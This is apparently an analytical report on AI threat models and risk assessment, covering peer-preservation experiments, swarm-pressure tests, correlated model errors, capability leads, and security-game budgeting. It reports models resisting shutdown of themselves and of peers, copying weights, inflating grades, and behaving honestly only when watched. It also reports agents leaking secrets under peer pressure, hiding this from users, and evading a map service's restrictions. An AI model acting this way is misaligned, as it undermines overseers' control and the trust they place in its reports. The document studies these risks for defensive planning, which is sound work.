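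All the models protected their peers to some extent. They inflated grades, switched off the shutdown mechanism, copied weights to another server, or behaved honestly only when they thought someone was watching. In the most extreme results, which came from specific scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. The models also protected peers with poor trust scores, though less.

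For rival developers' models to form an alliance, they must be willing to protect a competitor's models as well as their own developer's. The three trust scores can't show whether they are, because the scores describe the peer's record and not its developer. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* quotes Gemini 3 defending a peer called "Gemini Agent 2", so Gemini 3 may have believed, at least in that trial, that it was protecting another Gemini model. A better test would keep the trust score the same and change only the peer's developer.

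*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, supports the main finding but casts doubt on the exact percentages. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed something in the meantime. More reasoning also changed the rates, making Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less often.

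The replication's most useful addition was a test in which four models graded a human employee instead of an AI peer. The employee would lose their job if the score was too low, and everything else was unchanged. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI. This looks more like leniency towards colleagues than loyalty to other AIs, and it gives little support to the fear that AIs would side with one another against people. A company that uses one AI to grade another still can't trust the grades.

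The artificial set-up is the main reason for doubt. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind found that earlier cases of models resisting shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without that emphasis, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley team, told Kahn that her prompts did not include it. That answers DeepMind's objection, but a model that reads about a trusted colleague and is then put in charge of that colleague's survival may still be responding to the story. Song's team lists role-playing among the possible explanations, along with imitation of the training data, too broad an idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve others. When the team repeated the weight-copying test in software that companies use to build agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. This makes the finding more relevant to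 businesses, though the scenario was still invented.

The study shows that models from several developers have a similar tendency toward peer preservation, probably because of something their training has in common. This is not coordination as defined here, because the protected model sends no messages, agrees to no plan and may not know it is being protected. The shared tendency might make a bargain between models easier, but a bargain also requires the other side to do something in return, which the peer never had to do in these scenarios.

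The study gives assessors a reason to test models with peers as well as alone, because testing a model alone can miss behaviour that appears when it knows of a peer. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 per cent of trials on average when it knew that a peer existed, compared with 1 per cent when it did not.

### Pressure from a group of agents

A group might also pressure another developer's model into helping it. AE Studio tested this at an internal hackathon, and HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* gives the most detailed account. Agents running on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping a token, a kind of password, secret. On a forum they could use, 24 other agents offered the solution, but a newcomer first had to post its token and run an installation script that it had no reason to trust.

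| Situation | Posted the token | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|
| Forum with 24 agents (181 trials) | 15% | 24% |
| Ordinary help forum | 2% | 0% |
| Forum with 24 agents, not mentioned in the task (49 runs) | 6% | 10% |

The difference between the first two rows is large, but it is hard to say how much of it came from the crowd, because the 24 agents also demanded the token in exchange for their help. If the ordinary forum made no such demand, a single stranger with the same offer might have done nearly as well as 24. Agents were also more likely to run the script when the researchers told them that failure would lead to their replacement: 34 per cent did so, compared with 19 per cent of those that faced no threat.

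OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, whereas most of the leaked tokens came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Fifty refusals don't prove that a model will always refuse, since a model that complied 5 per cent of the time would still have about an 8 per cent chance of refusing in all 50 trials. Content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a complete score.

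TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* links the leaks to low prices. That may be right, but the two models that leaked the most also have open weights and come from different developers than the model that refused, so price may have little to do with the leaks.

Agents rarely reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, only 8 told their users, but all 43 admitted it when asked directly. For the script, 15 of 117 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals must include other runs, because 15 and 24 per cent of 181 trials are only about 27 and 43.

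AE Studio's chief scientist, Diogo de Lucena, does not interpret the results as agents going rogue. The agents were trying to finish a repair, and they gave the group what it asked for. A criminal who controlled such a group could gain the use of agents that belong to innocent companies and run on several developers' models. A threat model that lists only the computers and accounts a criminal controls at the start may therefore be too optimistic. Differences between models would limit such a criminal, who would have gained nothing from GPT-6.1-Sol in this test.

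### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can fail together without influencing each other. A hotel owner who has one developer's model check another's refunds is hoping that the two make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether models do. They took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Using only these questions prevents two good models from looking alike simply because both know the answers. If each question has four options, two models that pick a wrong answer at random will match a third of the time, so a much higher rate suggests that something connects their errors.

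Errors matched substantially more often between models with the same developer or architecture. They also matched more often between accurate models, even those from different developers. Buying from two developers is therefore still worthwhile, but the benefit may shrink as both developers' models improve.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also includes agreement on right answers and the probability that each model gives to each option. This picks up differences that a simple count misses, as when two models choose the same answer but one is nearly certain and the other is almost guessing. Corrections for chance usually take this form:

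similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The result is 0 if the models agree only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 4 per cent. They will choose the same wrong answer on a third of that 4 per cent, so the expected agreement is about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 79 per cent, their similarity is about 0.4.

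A high score may reflect the questions more than the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and an accurate model is more likely to choose them. The answer key may also contain mistakes, which would make two good models appear to share an error when both are right.

For many safety checks, the assessor needs to know how often both agents are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues instead measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. A refund claim is either genuine or false, so two agents that both misjudge it must give the same wrong answer, and by this measure their errors would match 100 per cent of the time whichever models the hotel used. If each agent approves 10 per cent of false claims, both will approve 1 per cent of them if their errors are independent and 10 per cent if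 the agents are identical. The hotel's owner can measure the rate for a real pair by giving both agents the same set of false claims.

Similar exam answers are also weak evidence of similar misconduct. Two models could give many of the same wrong answers about chemistry and still respond to an invitation to cheat as differently as the OpenAI and Anthropic models did in Vaid's experiments.

Models from competing companies may nevertheless be more closely related than they appear. Exame's *Eu sou o Claude* (2026) describes tests by Swarmchasers, a group that investigates AI agents from the traces they leave in public records. When the group asked models who they were, with no other instructions, Hy3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, called itself Claude in 29 of 36 tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. A model trained on another's answers can learn to introduce itself the same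 way, and it might also learn some of the other model's flaws. But neither model called itself Claude in 12 attempts in Chinese, and a false name is far from proof of how a model was trained. An assessor who needs two independent checkers should ask both developers where their training data came from.

### How long a lead lasts

To judge how many developers are dangerous, an assessor needs to know how far apart their models are in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has since changed hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1 held it for just over three months, the longest since GPT-4, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

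These figures give little support to the claim that one developer is already far ahead. But they may make the competition look closer than it is, because they measure each model's lead rather than each developer's. If a company released three record-breaking models in a row, seven weeks apart, it could lead for 21 weeks, but the figures would show three seven-week leads. A developer may also have a better model that it hasn't released.

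The United States has kept the lead in AI since 2023, although individual American models have lost it every few weeks. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier in that period has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The short leads of individual models are the relevant evidence for a threat model in which one company takes over, while the seven-month gap is more relevant to one in which a state does.

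Kokotajlo's range for a decisive lead, 0.3 to 3 years depending on the pace of progress, is a rough guide to how large a lead would have to be, but not to whether it would last. A lead of seven weeks (about 0.13 years) is too short even at the fastest pace he considered. A lead of seven months (nearly 0.6 years) would be enough if progress were at least 50 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

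A short lead today could become a larger gap in capability if AI starts to speed up its own development, because developers would make more progress in the same number of weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A seven-week lead therefore equals about one point at the old pace and about two at the new one. If progress became ten times faster and the second-placed developer stayed seven weeks behind, the gap would be about 20 points.

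The second-placed developer could close its seven-week gap by copying, or fall further behind if the leader's AI made discoveries that weaker systems couldn't reproduce. Past leads can't show which is more likely, because people did most of the research behind them. An assessor can reasonably treat a single dominant developer as unlikely this year and still plan for one, provided the plan includes warning signs, such as a developer holding the lead for many months while its margin in points keeps growing.

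### How soon others catch up

Open-weight models matter more than other followers because their developers can't take them back. If a developer discovers that a customer is planning an attack, it can close the customer's account, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate for Epoch that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. An Epoch analysis from October 2025 put the lag at three months.

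The number of people who could misuse a dangerous ability may therefore jump rather than grow steadily. At first, only a few developers and their approved customers have access to it. If the average lag holds, anyone who can run the open model gains access about four months later. Defenders have roughly that long to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the closed model can find.

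But the four-month lag is an average for general ability. Open models might become skilled at breaking into computers sooner and at designing pathogens later, especially if developers remove the relevant material from the training data. An assessor should measure the lag for the particular ability the threat model depends on.

Converting a lag in months into a capability gap is also risky. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should correspond to only 5 points. Both figures can be right if the best models improve in jumps, or if they improved unusually fast in early 2026. Someone who knew only the lag in months would have underestimated how much weaker the open models were.

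### Who has the computing power

A person who wants advice from a single copy of a downloaded model may need only one stolen or rented machine, but the huge numbers of copies that Karnofsky imagines would need a large share of the world's data centres. Concentration of computing power therefore matters more for some threat models than for others. If a few companies own most of the advanced chips, only those companies, their governments and their largest customers could train a leading model or run millions of copies, though far more people might be able to misuse a single copy.

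Figures on ownership also don't show who is using the machines. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, AI agents made more than 2,600 attempts to obtain data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried to get round its restrictions. Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026) reports that a group called Swarmchasers traced the agents to Tencent's cloud service. Swarmchasers estimated that up to 15 were running in parallel and found no sign that they communicated. Some clues pointed to Tencent's own models, but anyone can rent a cloud service, so tracing the agents to Tencent's doesn't show who ran them.

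Some of the agents said they were Claude when Swarmchasers asked them. The group then compared 426 of their programs with code written by 12 known models, and the style didn't match Claude's. It could not establish which model was behind the agents, or how many models were involved. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* reports that Tencent's AI unit confirmed on 16 October that the activity came from its evaluation of an external model, whose agents had browsed the web in ways the unit had not planned.

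If Tencent's account is right, one organisation set the agents' tasks and could have stopped them all by ending the evaluation. A threat model should therefore record a single source that used several instances. An investigator might have reported 15 actors by counting agents, or blamed Anthropic by believing the agents' own answers. Neither the owner of the computers nor the name a model gives itself is enough to identify an actor, though the owner is often the best person to ask.

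### Counting malicious groups

Developers sometimes publish cases in which they caught criminals or state-backed hackers using their models, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. These reports are the most direct evidence that separate malicious groups exist. A count based on them is best treated as a minimum, because it leaves out groups that nobody has noticed, and developers have no logs of what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. The count may also rise without any increase in the number of groups if developers get better at detecting misuse.

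Counts can be too high as well. Two developers may report the same group under different names, or one may treat two teams with the same sponsor as separate groups. A count of malicious groups can also include a gang that uses AI to write scam emails, though the gang may have neither the wish nor the ability to cause a catastrophe. An assessor should ask what each group was attempting and how far it got before adding it to the total.

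If two developers compare their lists, they can roughly estimate how many groups both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake:

estimated total = (groups found by A × groups found by B) / groups found by both

Suppose developer A has found 20 groups and developer B has found 15, with 5 groups on both lists. B found a quarter of the groups on A's list, so it has probably found about a quarter of all groups. The formula therefore gives a total of 60. Together the developers know of 30, so about half remain undetected.

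This works only if appearing on one list does not change a group's chance of appearing on the other. If the developers pass each other tips, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. If most groups use only one company's model, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. Groups that rely entirely on downloaded models appear on neither list, so an assessor has to estimate their number from other evidence, such as police investigations and victims' reports.

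## Calculating the risk and dividing a defensive budget

An estimate of how many actors are dangerous doesn't yet tell an assessor how much danger they pose. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any given year (both numbers are invented). If the ten are independent, then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent

The chance that all ten cause a disaster in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, which is too small to plan for.

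Now suppose the ten can only fail together, because they all run on one model and only a flaw in that model could cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster falls to 1 per cent, but if one happens, all ten happen at once.

Independent and dependent actors both cause an average of one disaster per ten years. The independent actors cause them one at a time, in roughly one year out of ten, while the dependent actors cause ten together about once a century. Which is worse depends on how the harm adds up. Ten simultaneous disasters may be far more than ten times as bad as one because nobody is left to send help, in which case dependence increases the expected harm. But if the first disaster does most of the damage, as the first release of a contagious disease might, dependence reduces the expected harm by making that first disaster rarer.

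### A fifth of the risk in common

Most groups of actors lie between these extremes. Engineers who estimate how often machinery breaks down have a simple way to describe such intermediate cases. A power station may have three pumps so that two can take over if one breaks, but the spares don't help if a flood stops all three. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, credits the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures and dates the first guideline to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

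The beta-factor model divides each component's failure rate into two parts. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, a share β comes from the common cause, and the remaining 1 − β is the component's own. For n actors that each have a yearly chance p of causing a disaster,

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − βp) × (1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ

chance of all n at once ≈ βp

If a fifth of each actor's risk comes from a common cause, that cause has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to disaster each year, and each actor adds a separate risk of 0.8 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 7.9 per cent.

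| Share of risk from the common cause (β) | At least one disaster | All ten at once | Average number of disasters in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10 |

Dependence between failures lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance of total failure, so the cautious assumption varies with the outcome the assessor fears. An assessor who thinks one disaster would be intolerable should err towards assuming independence, while one who thinks society could survive anything short of all ten disasters should err towards assuming a common cause.

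The model is crude because it assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* states, that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. AI systems more often share flaws in clusters. Suppose five of the ten actors use one base model and five use another, and each base model has its own 0.2 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. Compared with one shared base model, this barely changes the chance of at least one disaster, which goes from 7.9 to 8.1 per cent, but it cuts the chance of all ten from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 250,000. More detailed versions of the method use a separate fraction for failures in groups of two, three and so on, but they require an estimate of every fraction.

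Engineers can estimate β from records of past breakdowns. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so an assessor would have to estimate it from the share of smaller incidents that struck several organisations for the same reason. The four developers' breaches in Irregular's test environment would count as common-cause incidents. But minor incidents may share causes more or less often than disasters do, so it is safer to try a range of values. As β rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 8.7 to 5.4 per cent, but the chance of all ten rises fivefold. An assessor should therefore be much less confident about the chance of all ten.

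### Checkers, and a risk nobody knows

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards, except that the usual worry is that all of them will fail at once. The hotel owner's agents each approve 10 per cent of false refund claims. If a fifth of those mistakes have a common cause, two agents will both approve about 2.6 per cent of false claims, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. A third agent reduces this only to 2.05 per cent, and even ten agents could not get it below 2 per cent, because the common cause makes all of them approve that share of false claims.

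The third agent cuts the errors by about a fifth, whereas it would cut them tenfold if the agents' errors were independent. Rausand and Lundteigen say common causes matter because they can undo the benefit of having spares. A human clerk who also misses 10 per cent of false claims, but for unrelated reasons, would be a much better third checker, because the two agents and the clerk would together let through about 0.26 per cent.

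An assessor's ignorance can have a similar effect to a common cause. Suppose nobody knows whether each of the ten actors has a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent, and the two are equally likely. The average is 1 per cent, and the chance of a disaster in a single year is 9.2 per cent, close to the earlier 9.6 per cent. Over 20 years, however, the chance is 58 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if each actor's risk were known to be 1 per cent. It is lower because the low figure, if right, applies to every actor in every year. Compounding an uncertain yearly average over decades therefore exaggerates the long-run risk, and each year without a disaster is slight evidence for the lower figure.

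### Actors, attempts, success and harm

For deliberate misuse, an assessor can build up the yearly risk from parts:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It first estimates each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, then estimates how much AI would change it.

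Their fullest example concerns ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. They start from about 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply, and assume 200 of these are skilled groups of around ten people. Of those groups, 40 per cent target companies of the right size. Of the groups that do, 40 per cent both lock and steal files, and 29 per cent of those get in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Counting each person as an actor, instead of each group, would give about a hundred.

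They reason that a group with six people working on attacks could make about three attempts a week, or 150 a year. Past figures suggested about 350. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Ten groups would therefore make 2,000 attempts a year. If 2 per cent succeeded and each success cost $500,000 (both figures are invented), the expected harm would be $20 million a year.

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their uncertainty. The low ends of the two ranges give 75 attempts a year and the high ends give 20,000, though both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor, multiplies them and records the spread of results. They draw all the values in a round from one expert's answers, so that if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those estimates stay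 together.

The model requires an attacker to succeed at every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and an 80 per cent chance at each, an attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 59 per cent of the time. The four factors in the formula for expected harm are also multiplied together, so an AI that raised each by half would make the expected harm about five times as large.

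To estimate the real effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in the ransomware example would change if AI could solve particular test problems. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. By these estimates, the best AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The factor that contributed most varied between scenarios, but it was never attempts per actor. In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage, the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than they had been shown, which lowered the averages, so the apparent fall in risk may not be real.

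The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors and the amount of damage, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Even so, the number of actors, which determines whether a single-actor or a multi-actor threat model fits, is among the least certain inputs. The human experts also expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

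Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Their risk model leaves out defenders' responses and assumes that attackers can bypass an AI model's safeguards. They think it is more useful for comparisons, including one between two ways AI can help attackers. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, and "efficacy uplift" is an increase in the chance that each one succeeds. Volume uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs and data theft by slightly more skilled criminals. The distinction affects spending because defenders need cheap protection for everybody against many ordinary attacks, but stronger protection for the likeliest targets against a few much better ones.

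An average also doesn't show whether the actors behave independently. The $20 million could come from 40 unrelated attacks spread over the year, or from all ten groups learning of one software flaw in the same week. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount. To estimate that chance, the assessor would need something like β as well as the four factors.

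### Two units of defence

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a defender has two units of money to divide between two routes to disaster. A successful attack does 100 units of harm by route A and 40 by route B. If the defender spends x units on a route, an attack by that route succeeds with probability e^−x, where e is about 2.718. With no spending, every attack succeeds. One unit of spending lowers the chance to 37 per cent and two units to 14 per cent, so each extra unit reduces the chance by less than the one before.

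Consider first a single strategic attacker, who strikes once a year, sees the defences and takes the route with the greater expected harm. Strengthening a route that the attacker would not have chosen is a waste, so the defender should make the two equally unattractive. If a is the amount spent on A and b the amount spent on B,

100e^−a = 40e^−b, where a + b = 2

The answer is 1.46 units for A and 0.54 for B. The expected loss is 23.3 whichever way the attacker goes.

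Now replace the strategist with ten separate attackers who each strike once a year. One always uses route A. Nine always use route B, perhaps because it takes less skill. The expected loss is

100e^−a + 9 × 40e^−b

The defender should keep moving money to the route where it would prevent more loss, until moving more would gain nothing. This happens when 100e^−a = 360e^−b, which gives 0.36 units for A and 1.64 for B. The expected loss is then 139.6.

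| Plan | Spent on A | Spent on B | Loss from one strategic attacker | Loss from ten separate attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-heavy | 1.46 | 0.54 | 23.3 | 232.7 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 36.8 | 169.2 |
| B-heavy | 0.36 | 1.64 | 69.8 | 139.6 |

A defender who uses the B-heavy plan and then meets the strategist loses 3.0 times the minimum possible. One who uses the A-heavy plan and then meets the ten separate attackers loses 1.67 times the minimum. An even split is not the best plan in either case, but it limits the loss to 1.58 times the minimum against the strategist and 1.21 times against the ten.

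The table only partly shows one advantage of the A-heavy plan, which is that it limits the loss to 23.3 per attack whatever the attackers do. This is why ten attacks cause a total loss of 232.7. People preparing for the strongest adversary want this kind of guarantee, but against the ten separate attackers it results in 93 units of avoidable harm. The B-heavy plan offers no such guarantee, because it works only as long as the nine attackers on route B stay there. If they all learned to use route A, the ten attacks would cause a total loss of 698.

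The plans differ because of the ratio of attackers on the two routes, not simply because one world has more attackers. With one separate attacker on each route, the best split is 1.46 on A and 0.54 on B, the same as for the strategist. Money should move towards B only as attackers there outnumber those on A, and an even split is best when B has two and a half times as many. An assessor who cannot count the attackers may still be able to judge that ratio.

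### Choosing without knowing who will attack

If the defender can put a probability on each world, the usual method is to minimise the expected loss across both. Call the probability of the single strategist q. As long as q is below about 89 per cent, the best plan satisfies

b − a = ln(3.6 × (1 − q))

where ln is the natural logarithm. At even odds, this means 0.71 units for A and 1.29 for B, with an expected loss of 98.7. The B-heavy plan would lose 104.7 on average, and the A-heavy plan 128.0. The even split becomes the best plan when the strategist is 72 per cent likely. Only above 89 per cent should the defender adopt the A-heavy plan in full.

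The method favors B because ten attackers do more damage in total than one. That is reasonable if the defender cares about total harm. But few assessors could justify a particular value of q, and a wrong value could produce a plan far from the best one.

An alternative that requires no probabilities is to limit regret, the extra loss from not having chosen the best plan for the world that turns out to be real. The defender calculates the regret of each possible split in both worlds, then chooses the split whose larger regret is smallest. Here that split is 0.87 units for A and 1.13 for B, with a regret of 18.6 in either world.

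Regret also has weaknesses. If the defender measures it as a ratio instead of a difference, the best split changes to 1.16 and 0.84, and the loss is 34 per cent above the minimum in either world. Differences give more weight to the world with ten attackers, where losses are larger, while ratios treat the same percentage of excess loss as equally bad in both worlds. The result also depends on which worlds the defender lists. Adding a far-fetched one, such as fifty attackers on route B, can shift the whole budget towards it, because the method ignores how unlikely each world is.

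It seems best to use probabilities where there is evidence for them, such as counts of malicious groups, and to use regret as a check. In this example, both methods of measuring regret, as well as a wide range of probabilities, lead to allocating between 0.7 and 1.2 units to A. Even a defender who has no idea which world is real can therefore rule out both extreme plans.

The defender could also pay to investigate which world is real. At even odds, knowing for certain would reduce the expected loss from 98.7 to 81.4. Achieving the same reduction with stronger defences would take another 0.38 units of money. It would be worth giving up the same amount of the existing budget, nearly a fifth of the two units, for the answer. Real investigations are never certain, so they are worth less than this, and 0.38 units is an upper limit on what the defender should pay for one.

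### What security games add

The strategist in this example comes from security games, which are mathematical models of a defender protecting targets against an attacker who chooses which one to attack. In the common Stackelberg version, the defender commits to a plan first and the attacker responds to it. *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) lists the US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Los Angeles airport police among the organisations that have used such models.

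*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that doesn't know whether a terrorist is strategic and will respond to its defences, or is non-strategic and will attack fixed targets at fixed rates. It applies the same exponential formula for success to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million that the government shared among them in 2004. It then compares the losses from wrongly believing that the terrorist is strategic with the losses from wrongly believing the opposite. Planning for a strategic terrorist is usually the less harmful mistake, even when the chance of a non-strategic one is well above half.

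Shan and Zhuang's result supports planning around a single clever adversary when the doubt is about whether attackers adapt, but it doesn't tell an assessor how to deal with doubt about how many there are. They compare a terrorist who adapts with one who doesn't, and they keep the total probability of an attack the same in both cases. In the budget example, the non-strategic world has ten attacks instead of one. If the ten attackers made only one attack a year between them, in the same proportions, a defender choosing between the A-heavy and B-heavy plans should take the A-heavy one as long as the strategist is at least 17 per cent likely, which agrees with Shan and Zhuang. With all ten attacks, the A-heavy plan is better only if the strategist is at least 67 per cent likely.

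In *A Study on a Sequential One‐Defender‐N‐Attacker Game*, Xu and Zhuang (2019) object that researchers often treat several attackers as one player, and warn that this can lead to poor spending if the attackers have very different goals. The budget example shows this error on a small scale, where it causes 93 units of avoidable harm.

Attackers can also affect one another without cooperating. *Defending against multiple different attackers* (Hausken and Bier, 2011) models several attackers with different costs and valuations competing for one asset. A particularly strong attacker may take so much of the asset that the others withdraw because the remainder is no longer worth their effort. The defender then concentrates entirely on the strong attacker and can plan as if it were the only one, though the others might return if the defender removed it.

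That result depends on the attackers wanting a prize that can run out. Thieves who want customer records might leave a company alone once another gang has sold them all. People who want to spread a disease have no reason to stop just because someone else is also trying. An assessor can apply Hausken and Bier's reasoning to crime and to companies competing for a market, but should be cautious about applying it to people whose aim is destruction.

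Coordinated attackers raise a different problem because they can strike several targets at the same time. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) extends the usual model, in which an attacker hits one target, to cover this case. In the usual model, the best plan for a defender who commits first is often also a best plan if both sides choose simultaneously, but the two plans can differ when attackers hit several targets. The best defence can then depend on whether attackers are able to observe it before they act, and the defender has to decide how much to reveal.

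Simultaneous attacks can also do extra damage. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, criticise models that add up the harm from each target, because targets in a network depend on one another. Suppose a coordinated group attacks A and B together, and that success on both causes 300 units of harm beyond the usual 140 because the victims on each route had been relying on help from the other. If the two attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that both succeed is e^−a × e^−b, or e^−2, however the defender divides the money. The extra harm therefore raises the expected loss under the best plan from 46.5 to 87.1. The defender can reduce this extra loss only with a larger budget or a way to stop the attackers from acting together.

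Coordination among attackers is a common concern in this literature. Guo, An and colleagues (2016) note in *Coalitional security games* that earlier models treated attackers as independent, although terrorists and hackers communicate extensively and can become far more capable by forming coalitions. Gholami and colleagues suggest that a defender break up such groups by exploiting each member's self-interest.

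A defender could reduce total harm by deliberately leaving one area weaker, if doing so breaks up a partnership between attackers. Suppose two thieves can each steal 50 alone. If they cooperate, they steal an extra 20 between them and split the total equally, so each gets 60 and neither wants to leave. The defender then moves guards from one thief's area to the other's, so that one thief could steal 80 alone and the other only 20. Together they would still steal 120 and get 60 each, but the first thief now prefers to work alone. The partnership ends, and the total theft falls from 120 to 100.

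Something similar may have happened by accident among Google DeepMind's 100 copies of Gemini, some of which protested against cheating that left them fewer problems to solve. A developer could therefore try to arrange tasks so that one agent's cheating leaves the others worse off. The method would fail if the copies shared an aim that didn't depend on which of them achieved it, because the defender would have no separate interests to exploit.

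### Where AI breaks the assumptions

These models usually assume that the attackers' aims are known. Ríos Insua, Cano and colleagues (2016) point out that Hausken and Bier's analysis and several related ones rely on convenient assumptions about what everybody knows. Shan and Zhuang assume that the terrorist values each target exactly as the government does. These assumptions don't suit AI well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, and the harm to the company was incidental. A defender who expected them to choose the most harmful route would have guarded the wrong place. For a misaligned system, it may be better to ask what its task rewards and which routes lead to that reward, then allow for a large error in the answer.

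The number of attackers may change after the defender has spent the money. In the budget example there are always ten, but OpenAI's agents recruited hundreds of others to their attack within hours, and the release of an open-weight model can add many attackers at once. A plan for one strategist could therefore become wrong within months. This is a reason to keep part of the budget in reserve, or to spend it on defences that can be moved from one route to another.

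It is also harder to say whether an AI system counts as strategic. Zhuang and Bier (2007) distinguish terrorism from natural disasters because attackers adapt to defences. A refund agent that misreads an update does not adapt, so it resembles a natural disaster. A capable model pursuing a goal may look for another way when a defender blocks the first, even if it does not aim to harm anyone. Because the same model can behave either way depending on the task, an assessor may need to include both kinds of threat for one system.

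The defences may also share a flaw. The formula e^−x treats the safeguards on A and B as separate, but a developer may use one AI model to monitor both. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this model misses everything, making all the spending useless. The loss from the ten separate attackers, under the best plan, then rises from 139.6 to 171.6. Dividing the money differently would not reduce the additional loss, but using two unrelated monitoring systems would at least make it less likely that both routes were open at the same time. This risk is greatest when the monitor is a copy of the system it watches.

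Most of these models have a single defender with a single budget. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, in *Multidefender Security Games*, point out that systems such as power grids and transport networks have several decision-makers whose targets depend on one another. AI's defenders include developers, cloud companies, governments and the owners of whatever an attacker might break into. Suppose one company guards route A with one unit of money and another guards route B with one unit. The strategist attacks A, and the expected loss is 36.8. If the company on route B gave 0.46 of its unit to the company on route A, the expected loss would fall to 23.3. But the gift would make route B as attractive to the strategist as route A, so the company on route B has good reason to keep the money.

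## Deciding what to monitor

The organizations and people who defend against AI threats each see only part of what happens. A hotel owner can read the records of the hotel's own booking agent but not those of other hotels' agents. A developer can see the instances running on its own computers but not the copies of an open-weight model running on other people's. A government institute can test a model before release but may not see what it does once deployed. Defenders must therefore decide who monitors what, and the best arrangement depends on how many sources of danger they expect.

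| | Against one coordinated source | Against many sources |
|---|---|---|
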